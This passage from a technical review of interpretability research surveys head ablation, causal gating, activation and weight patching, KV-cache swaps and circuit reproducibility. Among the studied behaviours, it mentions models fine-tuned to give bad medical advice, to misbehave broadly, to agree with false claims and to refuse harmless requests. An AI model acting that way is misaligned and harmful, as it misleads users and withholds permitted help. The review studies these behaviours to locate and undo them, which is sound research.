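The best-studied case is the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, where three heads normally copy the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two ways other heads compensate when those three are ablated, an effect called self-repair. Backup heads attend more to the name and copy it themselves. Negative heads, which normally lower the name's score, attend to the name less and so lower its score less. Two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair.

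The term "backup" suggests that these heads are idle until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them are really counterweights, which oppose the main signal all the time. Instead of deleting a component, they varied the strength λ of the signal it carries, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They found that a later component's contribution to the right answer roughly follows a straight line:

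contribution = own + γλ

For example, a component whose own contribution is 0.5 and whose γ is −1.5 contributes −1.0 in the normal model, so it works against the right answer. With the signal removed, it contributes +0.5. Researchers running an ablation study would record a gain of 1.5 and call it repair, although the component follows the same rule in both cases.

When four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later neurons and other small directions followed such a line. On the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach also did, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 because they promote or suppress truth-related words, so the share may be lower elsewhere. But if they are right, single-head ablation understates the importance of some heads even in an undamaged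 model with no special backup machinery, because removing a head also removes the opposition to it.

### Fitting a gate to every head at once

One way around this problem is to let an algorithm adjust all the heads together. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 method that learned a mask over heads during training and so avoided testing hundreds of combinations. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, apply a similar idea to models that have finished training. They freeze the weights, multiply each head's output by a gate G between 0 and 1, and adjust the gates by gradient descent to minimise

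loss = −log P(correct text) − λ × (sum of σ⁻¹(G) over all heads)

where σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid, clipped so that it can't dominate, and λ is a setting unrelated to the signal strength above. A positive λ nudges gates towards 1 and a negative λ towards 0. If a head affects the task, the first term should outweigh the nudge. If it has no effect, its gate will go wherever the nudge pushes it.

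Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with no nudge, then continue from there twice, once with each sign. This gives two values for each head, G⁺ and G⁻:

| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score for this role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helps the task) | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering (hurts the task) | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

For instance, a head with G⁺ = 0.9 and G⁻ = 0.1 scores 0.81 for irrelevance and 0.1 for each of the other roles.

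Across four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about 26% of attention heads were facilitating on a set of syntax problems and 63% were irrelevant. On mathematics problems, 53% were facilitating, too many to count as sparse.

The most important result is that repeating the fit on the same frozen model with different random seeds finds different heads. Across ten fits on syntax, between 0.7% and 1.5% of heads were facilitating every time, but around 70% were facilitating at least once. The models evidently contain many different sets of heads that are sufficient for the task, so a single fit finds only one of them. The heads varied less on mathematics, where 18% to 38% were facilitating in all ten fits.

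This makes it hard to accept the claim in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that ablation has conclusively shown that heads specialise. Some heads probably do specialise. Nam and colleagues found that heads already linked by patching to particular steps of a task had clearly higher facilitating scores than the rest. But the role of most heads seems to depend on which others are active.

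Researchers can also use gates to test whether heads are necessary for one ability but not another. In a variant of the method, Nam and colleagues fitted a single set of gates to destroy Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's ability to follow written instructions while keeping its ability to learn from examples. On a task left out of the fitting, turning singular nouns into plurals, these gates cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. Gates fitted to do the reverse, sparing instruction following and destroying learning from examples, were less selective and cut accuracy with instructions to 21%.

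### Seventeen heads that undo bad medical advice

A greedy search builds a set of attention heads one head at a time. A study posted on a forum in August 2026 used this method to repair a fine-tuned model by patching in activations from the original model, before fine-tuning. The study has one author, who calls it exploratory, and it used one random seed and a few dozen test questions.

The fine-tuned model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with LoRA to give bad medical advice. The author divided it into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP layers, ran the clean and fine-tuned models on the same prompt, and patched selected units by copying their outputs from the clean model into the fine-tuned one. The author took the 200 units that ranked highest for weight change, patched each one alone, and kept those that clearly improved answers to multiple-choice medical questions. Each remaining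 unit was also tested on general science questions. The author then added these units one at a time, retested the whole set after each addition, and rejected any unit that didn't help or that lowered performance too much on the science questions.

Retesting the whole set lets the search find heads that work together. But the earlier step tests each unit alone, so it could discard a head that matters only in combination with others.

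The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19 of 28, and no MLP slices. Another language model then graded written answers to 36 held-out questions without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
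| Fine-tuned, with one direction removed from its activations | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, with an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Fine-tuned, with one learned feature suppressed | 1 | 4 | 31 |

Few-shot prompting (putting example answers in the prompt) beat every method that edited activations except the 17-head patch, and it needs no access to the model's internals. It left nine unsafe answers, compared with one for the patch.

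The patch replaces the fine-tuned outputs of these heads, so it shows that those outputs together were necessary for most of the bad advice. The evidence that these particular heads matter more than others is weaker. Patching them improved the multiple-choice score by 8.0 points, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units, but the random set was not graded on written answers. Patching the chosen heads also changed the science score by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the random set, so some of their effect was unrelated to medicine.

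The author had not yet tested whether the heads are sufficient to cause the behaviour by patching the fine-tuned model's 17 heads into the clean one. Instead, the author added a single direction to the clean model, the average difference between the two models' activations. On multiple-choice questions, this eliminated the model's preference for safe answers, which fell from 25.1 points to −0.2, while a random direction of equal size only lowered it to 19.9. In written answers, the gap between the two directions was much smaller. The clean model gave 14 safe answers out of 15 with no direction added, 9 with the real direction and 12 with the random one. The heads found by the search may also matter less for written answers, since the search chose them by multiple-choice scores.

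The heads' layers fit the claim about the middle of the network, but the absence of MLP slices counts against the part about MLPs. According to the author, the LoRA adapter was on an MLP matrix, which would mean the heads only passed on a change stored in that matrix. But then the heads' own weights would not have changed, so they should all have tied at zero when the search ranked units by weight change, and it is hard to see how so many got through that step. Until this is explained, the result is better evidence about which heads mediate the behaviour than about where training stored it.

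A repeat of the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with similar training, found a set of 14 units that raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. The search had to be adjusted for Llama because the limit on science losses that worked for Qwen had stopped it at five units.

### Heads that seem to emerge in reasoning training

Patching a clean model's heads into a fine-tuned one assumes that both use roughly the same heads. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, claim that training for reasoning brings new ones into play, which are negligible in the base model and critical afterwards. They extracted pathways with EAP-IG before and after training and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the later pathway. The base model for most of the comparisons was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose own pathway had 56 heads on problems from AIME,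 an American mathematics competition:

| Training | Emergent heads | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation (imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions) | 32 | Early to middle layers |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions | 34 | Middle to late layers |
| Reinforcement learning on the same problem set | 19 | Spread out |
| Reinforcement learning on school word problems | 20 | Spread out |

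In supervised fine-tuning, about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem, heads appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that supervised training accumulates heads while GRPO searches for a small useful set. But supervised training used a learning rate 8 to 40 times as high as GRPO's, which might explain much of the difference. The heads' locations also varied by model. In Llama-3.2-1B, supervised training added heads in early to middle layers, and GRPO eventually added many there too.

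The comparison also may not separate reasoning from writing style. Each model's pathway is found using its own style of answer, with the other model's style as the corrupted prompt. The base model's answers open with phrases like "To determine the" and the reasoning model's with "Okay, so I have this problem". A head could therefore count as emergent because it responds to the chattier opening, even if it does no reasoning.

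Ablation should settle whether the new heads are critical. Park and colleagues zeroed about five to ten heads at a time in two distilled models, with these results on AIME 2024 and on AMC, an easier competition:

| Heads disabled | 1.5B: AIME | 1.5B: AMC | 7B: AIME | 7B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the base model's pathway | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
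| Heads from a trivia pathway | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model, disabling the emergent heads raised the AIME score by the equivalent of four problems. On AMC, the smaller model lost more from disabling heads that were supposedly important only before training.

The largest effect was for supervised fine-tuning, where disabling the emergent heads brought scores on three mathematics tests close to zero. The comparison scores, with no heads disabled, are from the base model. If the experiment also disabled the heads in the base model, that model already depended on them before training, so they can't have been negligible there. Park and colleagues write that the collapse occurred at every checkpoint, but removing the trivia heads also made the smaller distilled model's scores collapse,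 and they report no results for disabling random sets of heads of the same size. Zeroing a few important heads may be enough to break a small model. In a pilot using mean ablation, disabling either emergent heads or base-model heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50.

Scaling the heads' output also gave inconclusive results. For the heads that emerged early in GRPO training on word problems, either multiplying their output by 1.3 or halving it improved the base model's score on MATH, a broader set of problems. Each change also lowered its AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3. The study therefore shows that training changes which heads EAP-IG identifies and that disabling some of them changes performance, but not that the new heads are necessary for reasoning in particular.

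### Teaching a task through a few heads

Training can also be confined to chosen heads from the start, and this gives the clearest evidence that a few are enough. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) does this in two steps, keeping all the original weights frozen. It first learns a scaling vector A for every head, which changes the head's output z to (1 + A) ⊙ z, with a penalty that keeps most scalings small. It then selects the heads with the largest scaling vectors, discards the scalings, and learns one offset vector v for each head, so that the head's output becomes z + v at every token position.

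LoFiT selected 3% of the attention heads, or 16 in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B. For comparisons with LoRA, it used 10%, or 48, 96 and 160 heads respectively. In Llama 2-7B, LoFiT trained about 12,000 parameters in its final step and LoRA trained 4.19 million, yet LoFiT's average score on tests of truthfulness and reasoning was slightly higher (74.1 against 72.6). LoFiT did worse than LoRA on Gemma and a little worse on commonsense and mathematics questions. These experiments used at most 500 training examples per task.

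Yin and colleagues tested their choice of heads by training offsets on the same number of randomly chosen heads. The models averaged 73.4 across three models and three tasks with the selected heads, and 69.4 with the random ones. Untrained, they average about 38.5 on the same measures, so training random heads produced nearly nine tenths of the improvement gained from the selected heads.

The average covers large differences between tasks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, Llama 2-7B scored 58.1 with the selected heads and 46.6 with random ones. Heads chosen for another task also did worse than the selected ones. On a set of family-relationship puzzles, Llama 2-13B did slightly better with random heads than with the selected ones. A small set of heads can therefore be enough to teach a model a task, but for some tasks almost any small set will do. Adewuyi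 and colleagues found something similar when they trained random 1% subsets of a model's weights.

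## Where a fine-tuned behaviour starts and how it reaches the answer

Patching 17 heads undid most of a model's bad medical advice. This result has three possible explanations. Training might have changed the heads' own weights to produce the bad advice, the heads might have gathered and passed on a signal from other components, or they might have turned an already determined answer into words. Activation patching can't distinguish between these explanations because a component's output depends on both its own weights and its input from earlier layers.

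In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the three roles source, aggregation or routing, and execution. Their experiments suggest that middle-layer attention heads mostly do routing. That would explain why the middle of a model so often looks critical even when a new behaviour starts elsewhere.

### Why the middle can look more important than the source

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in capital letters when asked to. Training changes 20 neurons in early MLPs so that each adds 0.05 to a signal. An attention head in a middle layer adds up these contributions and copies the total of 1 to the end of the prompt. Two neurons in late layers each turn half of that total into a higher score for capital letters. Training leaves the head and the two late neurons unchanged. In the base model, the signal is zero at every stage.

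A researcher can now copy either the activations or the weights of chosen parts from the fine-tuned model into the base model. The table shows how much of the final score each swap restores:

| Parts swapped | Activations copied | Weights copied |
|---|---|---|
| One early neuron | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All 20 early neurons | 1 | 1 |
| The middle head | 1 | 0 |
| One late neuron | 0.5 | 0 |

Activation patching ranks the middle-layer attention head first and each early neuron last, although everything the model learned is in the early neurons. Ablation gives the same ranking, because removing the head eliminates the behaviour, while removing one early neuron weakens it by only 5%.

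### Swapping weights instead of activations

Weight patching is grafting applied to one head or one neuron at a time. Sun and colleagues give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same prompt, copy the tuned weights of one component into the base model, and measure how much of the difference between the two models this removes. For a neuron, they copy all its input and output weights. For a head, they copy only the query and output matrices, because in many recent models several heads share key and value matrices.

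The experiments used three pairs of Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and six tasks from IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. The tasks are to write in capital letters, use no commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, highlight a given number of passages, and put the answer in quotation marks. Most of the detailed results are for the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B.

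A single neuron will rarely change a whole written answer, so the researchers measured an internal signal. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one chosen position:

v = average of (stream with the instruction − stream without it)

To choose a layer for this direction, they added the direction to the base model at different layers and checked how well the model then followed the instruction. Middle to late layers worked best on all six tasks. A component's score is the usual recovery share, measured with F, the similarity between v and the residual stream at that layer.

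Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest. Sun and colleagues therefore screened neurons with an approximation, which multiplies each weight's change by the slope of F with respect to that weight. This took 6 seconds for the smallest model and 28 seconds for the largest. The two methods shared 80% of their top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model but only about half in the two larger models, so the rankings for the larger models are rougher.

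### From early neurons to middle heads to late neurons

For comparison, the researchers also patched activations between the same two models, using the same prompts and internal signal. On the capital-letters task, activation patching picked out attention heads in the middle layers and some neurons near them, while weight patching mostly picked out neurons in the early layers. The two lists overlapped little.

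Removing a few of the middle-layer attention heads sharply reduced performance, but copying their tuned weights into the base model recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons hurt performance more, and copying in their tuned weights recovered more. These neurons also seemed to work as a group, since no single one accounted for the behaviour but performance collapsed abruptly once the researchers had removed enough of them. Neurons after the layer where the researchers measured the signal were both necessary and largely sufficient, and their effects added up more gradually. Many of these late neurons promote recognisable output words, which fits a role in executing the task.

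In the tuned model, the middle-layer heads also paid much more attention to the instruction than random heads did, and much more than the same heads did in the base model. When Sun and colleagues traced which weight changes supplied the top 20 heads, the neurons they found for each head overlapped by an average of 34% to 37%, depending on the model, with the early neurons from weight patching. Random sets would hardly overlap. But some of this overlap comes from the method itself, because the tracing multiplies the same weight changes by closely related slopes.

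These results support a special role for the middle layers, mainly through their attention heads. They also fit the rankings in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, where early layers mattered most.

The evidence for an early source has two weaknesses. First, the head test leaves out the key and value matrices. Several of the training and grafting studies found value matrices to be the most useful part of attention, so heads might look more like sources if the test included them. Second, weight patching probably favours early layers. A tuned middle-layer head copied into the base model may depend on a signal that only tuned early neurons produce. Its weights would then score near zero even if the full behaviour needs them. One could check this by copying the early neurons first and then testing whether adding the heads' weights has any further effect.

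Sun and colleagues left out the other IFEval tasks because they couldn't find a direction that reliably steered the base model on them. A single direction already works fairly well for the tasks they kept, so these may be easier than most to describe as a chain of source, routing and execution.

In a practical check, copying the highest-ranked 5% of heads and neurons into the base models recovered a substantial part of the instruction-following performance. Weights chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching. As a share of the model, the selection is still hundreds of times larger than the 0.01% grafts in RoBERTa.

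### Copying what the model stored about the prompt

A model uses the same attention heads and MLPs at every token, so a list of components doesn't show at which tokens they matter. Fine-tuning could change how the model processes the prompt, how it generates the answer, or both.

Loos and Eberle separate these by swapping the KV cache, which stores each token's keys (the labels that attention matches) and values (the information it copies) so the model doesn't have to recompute them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through this cache.

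Copying the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model tests whether the altered reading of the prompt is sufficient for the new behaviour, and the reverse swap tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Loos and Eberle made both swaps at three levels of coverage:

- the prompt without its last token
- the whole prompt
- the prompt and the answer written so far

At the third level, one model chooses each new word and the other model then supplies the stored key and value for it.

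They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks each, using LoRA, and sampled 20 answers per test prompt. (Most attention layers in Qwen3.5 compress earlier tokens into a running summary instead of storing a key and value for each, so there the researchers swapped the summary.) The tasks fall into three groups:

| Behaviour | Fine-tuned cache in the base model | Base cache in the fine-tuned model |
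|---|---|---|
| Conventions: answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, reasoning step by step | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| Dispositions: broad misbehaviour after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice; agreeing with false claims | Appears to a substantial degree, given enough of the cache | Mostly disappears, though agreement with false claims often needs a larger swap |
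| Capabilities: extracting JSON records, parsing requests into a fixed scheme, transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols | Mostly does not appear | Mostly survives while the swap covers only the prompt |

The size of the effect varies. All-lowercase writing reached about 48% when the base Qwen2.5 model used the fine-tuned model's cache. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 7.2% of its answers to unrelated questions. The base model never did so with its own cache, but did in 4.8% of answers with the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt and answer. This is two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate, though the behaviour was rare even in that model.

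### Why capabilities stay behind

The base model can follow all four conventions when explicitly prompted to. A fine-tuned cache may work similarly, by giving the base model the equivalent of an instruction it can already follow. Loos and Eberle suggest that for such behaviours, LoRA acts like learned steering written into the stored prompt.

The JSON task is different because the model has to turn lines from shipping lists into records with particular names, units and codes that appear only in the training data. Reading the prompt in a new way doesn't seem to supply these, at least not in a form the base model can use. The parsing task likewise depends on 117 categories and 77 labels that never appear in the prompt.

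Strict scoring could exaggerate the contrast, because a JSON record with one wrong field counts as a complete failure. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the patched model's next-word probabilities also stayed closer to the base model's for the capabilities than for the other tasks.

The cache can also hold a capability. Loos and Eberle cite work in which caches trained for this purpose matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Their own experiments measured only where ordinary fine-tuning puts the new behaviour.

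When the swap also covered the answer, the fine-tuned models lost much of their ability to extract JSON and parse requests. In parsing, 17% to 41% of the answers collapsed into repeating loops, so the loss isn't clean evidence that this ability depends on the cache.

### A few tokens with a large effect

Whether a disposition transfers can depend on whether the cache includes a single token. In the Qwen models, the fine-tuned cache without the last prompt token was not enough to produce the broad misbehaviour in the base model, but the fine-tuned model still relied on that partial cache. The misbehaviour required both the altered cache and the altered weights, like the AND gate described earlier.

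To see which tokens matter, Loos and Eberle swapped the cache one token at a time and compared the patched model's next-word probabilities with those of the two original models:

closeness to the fine-tuned model = D(base) / (D(base) + D(fine-tuned))

D measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the named model's. If the patched model is 0.6 away from the base model and 0.2 away from the fine-tuned one, its closeness to the fine-tuned model is 0.75.

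In Qwen2.5, closeness rose quickly while the swap was still within the system prompt (the standing instruction before the user's message) for German, lowercase, step-by-step reasoning and two of the three misalignment tasks. The rise was largest at a few tokens, including those that spell the model's name. Extending the swap through the user's message usually changed closeness little. Closeness then rose again at the chat-template tokens, which mark where the message ends and the answer begins, and this second rise was large for the dispositions.

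Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests. For conventions and dispositions, closeness was still only 0.02 to 0.17 at the end of the user's message, so almost all of the shift came from the nine template tokens after the message.

These tokens are the same in every training example, which may make it easy for training to store a general change there. The measure compares two distances without showing how large they are, so a patched model that is equally far from both originals scores 0.5 even if it behaves like neither. This is less of a concern because the results from written answers mostly agree with the curves.

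The same swap can remove wanted behaviour. Loos and Eberle cite a study in which most of the instruction-tuned models tested became more harmful when they used the base model's key-value cache, and the values mattered more than the keys. If this finding holds more widely, it strengthens the case for including value matrices in weight patching.

### How stronger training changes the picture

The results above come from LoRA training at a learning rate of 0.00001. At higher rates the fine-tuned model depends less on its own cache. The clearest case is the Qwen2.5 model trained to answer in German, which Loos and Eberle tested with the base model's cache for every prompt token except the last:

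| Training | Learning rate | German answers with the base cache |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | about 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | about 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 60–62% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 97% |

Full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve as LoRA at a learning rate about eight times as high. LoRA's rank made no difference at the default learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00005, however, the share of German answers was 10–17% for ranks up to 8 and 65% for rank 512.

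For most of these models, the cache could also make the base model answer in German, so either the cache or the weights alone were enough. After full fine-tuning at the highest rate, the cache produced German in only 21% of the base model's answers, although the fine-tuned model itself nearly always answered in German. The training method can therefore determine whether the same simple behaviour requires the cache, can come from either the cache or the weights alone, or depends mainly on the weights.

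The division between conventions and capabilities is partly a result of training at a low learning rate. LoRA training commonly uses rates of 0.0001 or more, and at those rates the German habit no longer depended on the fine-tuned cache. The results for capabilities were more stable. Even at 0.0001, the base model produced no correct JSON records or parses when given the fine-tuned cache.

### Two routes to a newly learned fact

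New facts are a useful test because the base model can't have learned them before fine-tuning. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) taught four models which actors had starred together in invented films, then gave them prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". The models were Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT2-XL, all fully fine-tuned with AdamW on just under 10,000 short texts.

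Dynamic weight grafting is a form of grafting that chooses weights separately for each token and component. It leaves the residual stream in place and changes only what the chosen component does with it, so it does not attribute earlier layers' work to a late MLP. Replacing the residual stream at a given layer would erase what the receiving model had computed up to that point.

The researchers first used fine-tuned weights for every layer at selected tokens. Using them only at the name of the first actor and the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the fine-tuned performance. Using them everywhere except those two places gave almost no correct answers.

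Fine-tuned weights at a single position were sometimes enough to produce the new fact. With them only at the last token, Gemma had the right name among its five most likely next tokens in 53% of cases, against 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. The last token can therefore recall a fact even when the base model has processed the actor's name, a route Nief and colleagues call recall. With fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name, the figure for GPT2-XL was 28%. In this route, called enrichment, the model adds the new fact while processing the name, and the base model retrieves it later. Later tokens can access the name only through its stored keys and values, so this amounts to swapping a small part of the KV cache. A newly learned fact can therefore pass through the cache to some extent, unlike the JSON rules.

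The top-five measure is generous. One example from Gemma, with only the last token grafted, counted as a success even though the right name had a probability of 4% and a wrong name 49.5%. Nief and colleagues chose the measure because the models were often unsure whether to continue with a name, a film title or a word like "the". Both routes looked weaker when only the most likely token counted. In a smaller test, with Gemma trained on Wikipedia articles about recent films, the same two routes appeared but were again weaker.

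To find the components behind recall, the researchers used a known limitation of language models. A model that learns that actor A starred with actor B often can't name A when asked who starred with B. They trained one model on facts in a single order and another on both orders. Both models had already learned the form of the task, so the main difference between them was the reversed facts. The researchers then grafted parts of the second model into the first at the last token.

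In Gemma and Llama, the attention output matrices and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the missing performance. Using the MLPs without the output matrices lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The rest of the attention mechanism added little when both models had learned the task's format.

This differs from the result for instruction following, where the weight changes that mattered most seemed to be in early neurons. Neither study puts the main source in middle-layer MLPs. The difference may be due to what the models learned, since a model must recognise an instruction early to follow it but need not recall a name until it answers. But the methods also differ, because weight patching was scored on an internal signal and dynamic grafting on the answer.

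Both studies of token position suggest that heavier training gives a model more than one way to produce the same behaviour. When Nief and colleagues lowered the learning rate tenfold and mixed in ordinary text, each route became less able to produce the fact on its own. Loos and Eberle found that lower learning rates left the German habit dependent on its cache.

### Which behaviours a single map describes well

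A list of critical components is most useful when a behaviour has one main route that narrows to a few components. Conventions and dispositions trained gently with LoRA probably come closest to this. Their effects pass through a limited set of prompt tokens, and the instruction-following results suggest that a few heads could carry such a signal. The list would show where to block the behaviour if it also gave the token positions. A head might matter only for what it reads from the template, so disabling it at every position could do unnecessary damage.

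A list that scores components by removing them one at a time describes newly learned facts poorly. If enrichment and recall can each supply an answer, this method can make both routes look unimportant. It also works badly for a group of early neurons that matter only together, because each neuron gets a low score.

For capabilities such as JSON extraction, current evidence shows that the fine-tuned weights have to act while the model writes the answer. It doesn't show whether they act through a few components used repeatedly or through a large part of the network. A map made only from activations at the end of the prompt would miss much of this computation.

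The training recipe limits how far any of these maps generalises. One could train the German habit at a low and a high learning rate, then graft the same components at the prompt tokens alone and at the answer tokens alone. If the important components changed with the learning rate, there would be no single map for "answering in German", even within one model.

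## Whether the same pathway appears under another seed or dataset

A map of a model's important components should at least come out the same when only the random choices behind the experiment change. Those choices enter at five points:

| Source of variation | What a repeat changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Search seed | The random numbers in the algorithm that looks for the pathway | The model and the prompts |
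| Prompt sample | The prompts on which the algorithm scores components | The model |
| Adapter's initial values | The random matrix from which LoRA starts | The base model and the training data |
| Fine-tuning seed | The order of the training examples and other randomness in training | The base model and the training data |
| Pre-training seed | The base model itself | The architecture and the pre-training text |

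Repeating a search with a new seed or new prompts shows how reliable the search is on one fixed model. Researchers have to train the model again to learn whether training puts a behaviour in the same place each time. This takes more compute, and most studies don't do it.

### Which heads survive pruning in BERT

In an early study, *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) did vary the fine-tuning seed. They used BERT-base, which has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs and, like RoBERTa, processes a whole text at once. They fine-tuned it on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Each task needs a new output layer on top of BERT, and they repeated every experiment with five random initializations of that layer.

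They then pruned each fine-tuned model. To score a head, they multiplied its output by a number ξ, which is normally 1, and calculated

importance = average over examples of | slope of the loss with respect to ξ |

They scored MLPs in the same way. They removed the lowest-scoring heads and MLPs in rounds for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance, and compared which heads survived under the five seeds. Their measure of agreement was Fleiss' kappa:

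kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that agree no more than chance. It was between 0.15 and 0.32 on every task. If half of the heads survive in each run, this is equivalent to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.40 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 for random sets. The sets of surviving heads therefore overlapped somewhat more than chance across seeds, but the heads that survived in one run were a poor predictor of those that survived in another.

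Prasanna and colleagues attribute the variation across seeds to the importance scores. Most heads and MLPs had similarly low scores, so removing any of them had about the same effect, and tiny differences determined which were pruned. A smaller group of components survived under all five seeds. On most tasks, this group held only 10% to 26% of the model's weights, and using it alone lowered performance by about 10 points on average.

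The general location of the important components was easier to recognise than the individual heads. On QNLI, the question-answering task from the grafting experiments, the important heads tended to be in the early and middle layers, and the important MLPs more in the middle. This modestly supports the claim about middle-layer MLPs.

A pathway can also differ between seeds because the model learned no consistent pattern for the task. This apparently happened with BERT on WNLI, whose training and test sets contain similar sentences with opposite labels. Every seed gave a completely different set of components.

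The results may exaggerate the problem for current decoder models, which usually generate answers through their existing output layer. This avoids the randomness of initializing a new layer, but the order of the training examples still varies.

### New prompts in the same model

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, kept the model fixed and mainly varied the prompts. They treat a pathway as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. A researcher wants to know a component's average effect over all the prompts that could represent a task, but a search uses only a few hundred of them.

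They used the bootstrap to measure the sampling error. They drew 100 samples from the original prompts, each the same size as the original set, and ran the whole search on each sample. They put each prompt back after drawing it, so some prompts appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. On average, a bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original prompts. The tasks were the one with two named people, subject-verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. The models were GPT-2 Small and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

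They found variation at each stage of the search. An edge's exact effect, measured by real patching on the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, differed widely from prompt to prompt. Gradient-based estimates, including EAP-IG, added error. Choosing which edges to keep then turned small differences in score into large differences in the pathway.

A cut-off can select different edges from different samples of prompts. Suppose one edge has an average effect of 0.50 and another 0.49, the effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the cut-off falls between the two edges. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will have the higher measured average in about 36% of samples. A model with tens of thousands of edges can have many such near-ties around the cut-off.

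Méloux and colleagues also reworded the prompts, changed the corrupted versions, and switched between averaging methods and between variants of EAP. Nearly all the changes produced substantially different pathways. When they varied several settings at once in GPT-2 Small, no method was consistently more stable than the others. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the pathway changes.

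### The baseline that a before-and-after comparison needs

Low overlap between the pathways of a base model and its fine-tuned version is evidence of a change only if repeated searches of the base model find pathways that overlap more with one another.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured this kind of baseline in five pre-trained Pythia models, with no fine-tuning. The task was to copy a word. Each prompt contains five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. Four conditions used words from different levels of frequency in the pre-training text, and a fifth used a mixture weighted by natural frequency. Three independent samples of prompts per condition for each model gave 75 pathways in all. The search method, ACDC, removes connections that hardly affect the model's output.

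The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between the edges of two pathways:

| Model | New sample, same condition | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, most of the difference between the pathways for rare and common words also appears between any two samples. The similarity between rare-word and common-word pathways is 0.366, compared with a baseline of 0.385. The gap of 0.019 is statistically reliable but small, and the researchers estimate that detecting gaps of this size takes two to five samples per condition.

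Researchers can test whether fine-tuning changed a pathway by extracting several pathways from the base model and several from the fine-tuned model, each from a different sample of prompts. A difference between the two models is evidence that training changed the pathway only if pathways overlap less between the models than within each model.

The same issue affects the change rate that Wang and colleagues used for their arithmetic models, which counts edges that enter or leave the pathway between checkpoints. If two pathways both have n edges and a Jaccard similarity of J, the number of edges that differ is

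2n × (1 − J) / (1 + J)

This is 22% of n when J = 0.8, and 89% when J = 0.385, the value for Pythia-1.4B. Two searches of an unchanged model could thus produce a high change rate. If Wang and colleagues used the same prompts at every checkpoint, the artificial part of their rate is probably much smaller, though not zero.

### Different connections with the same performance

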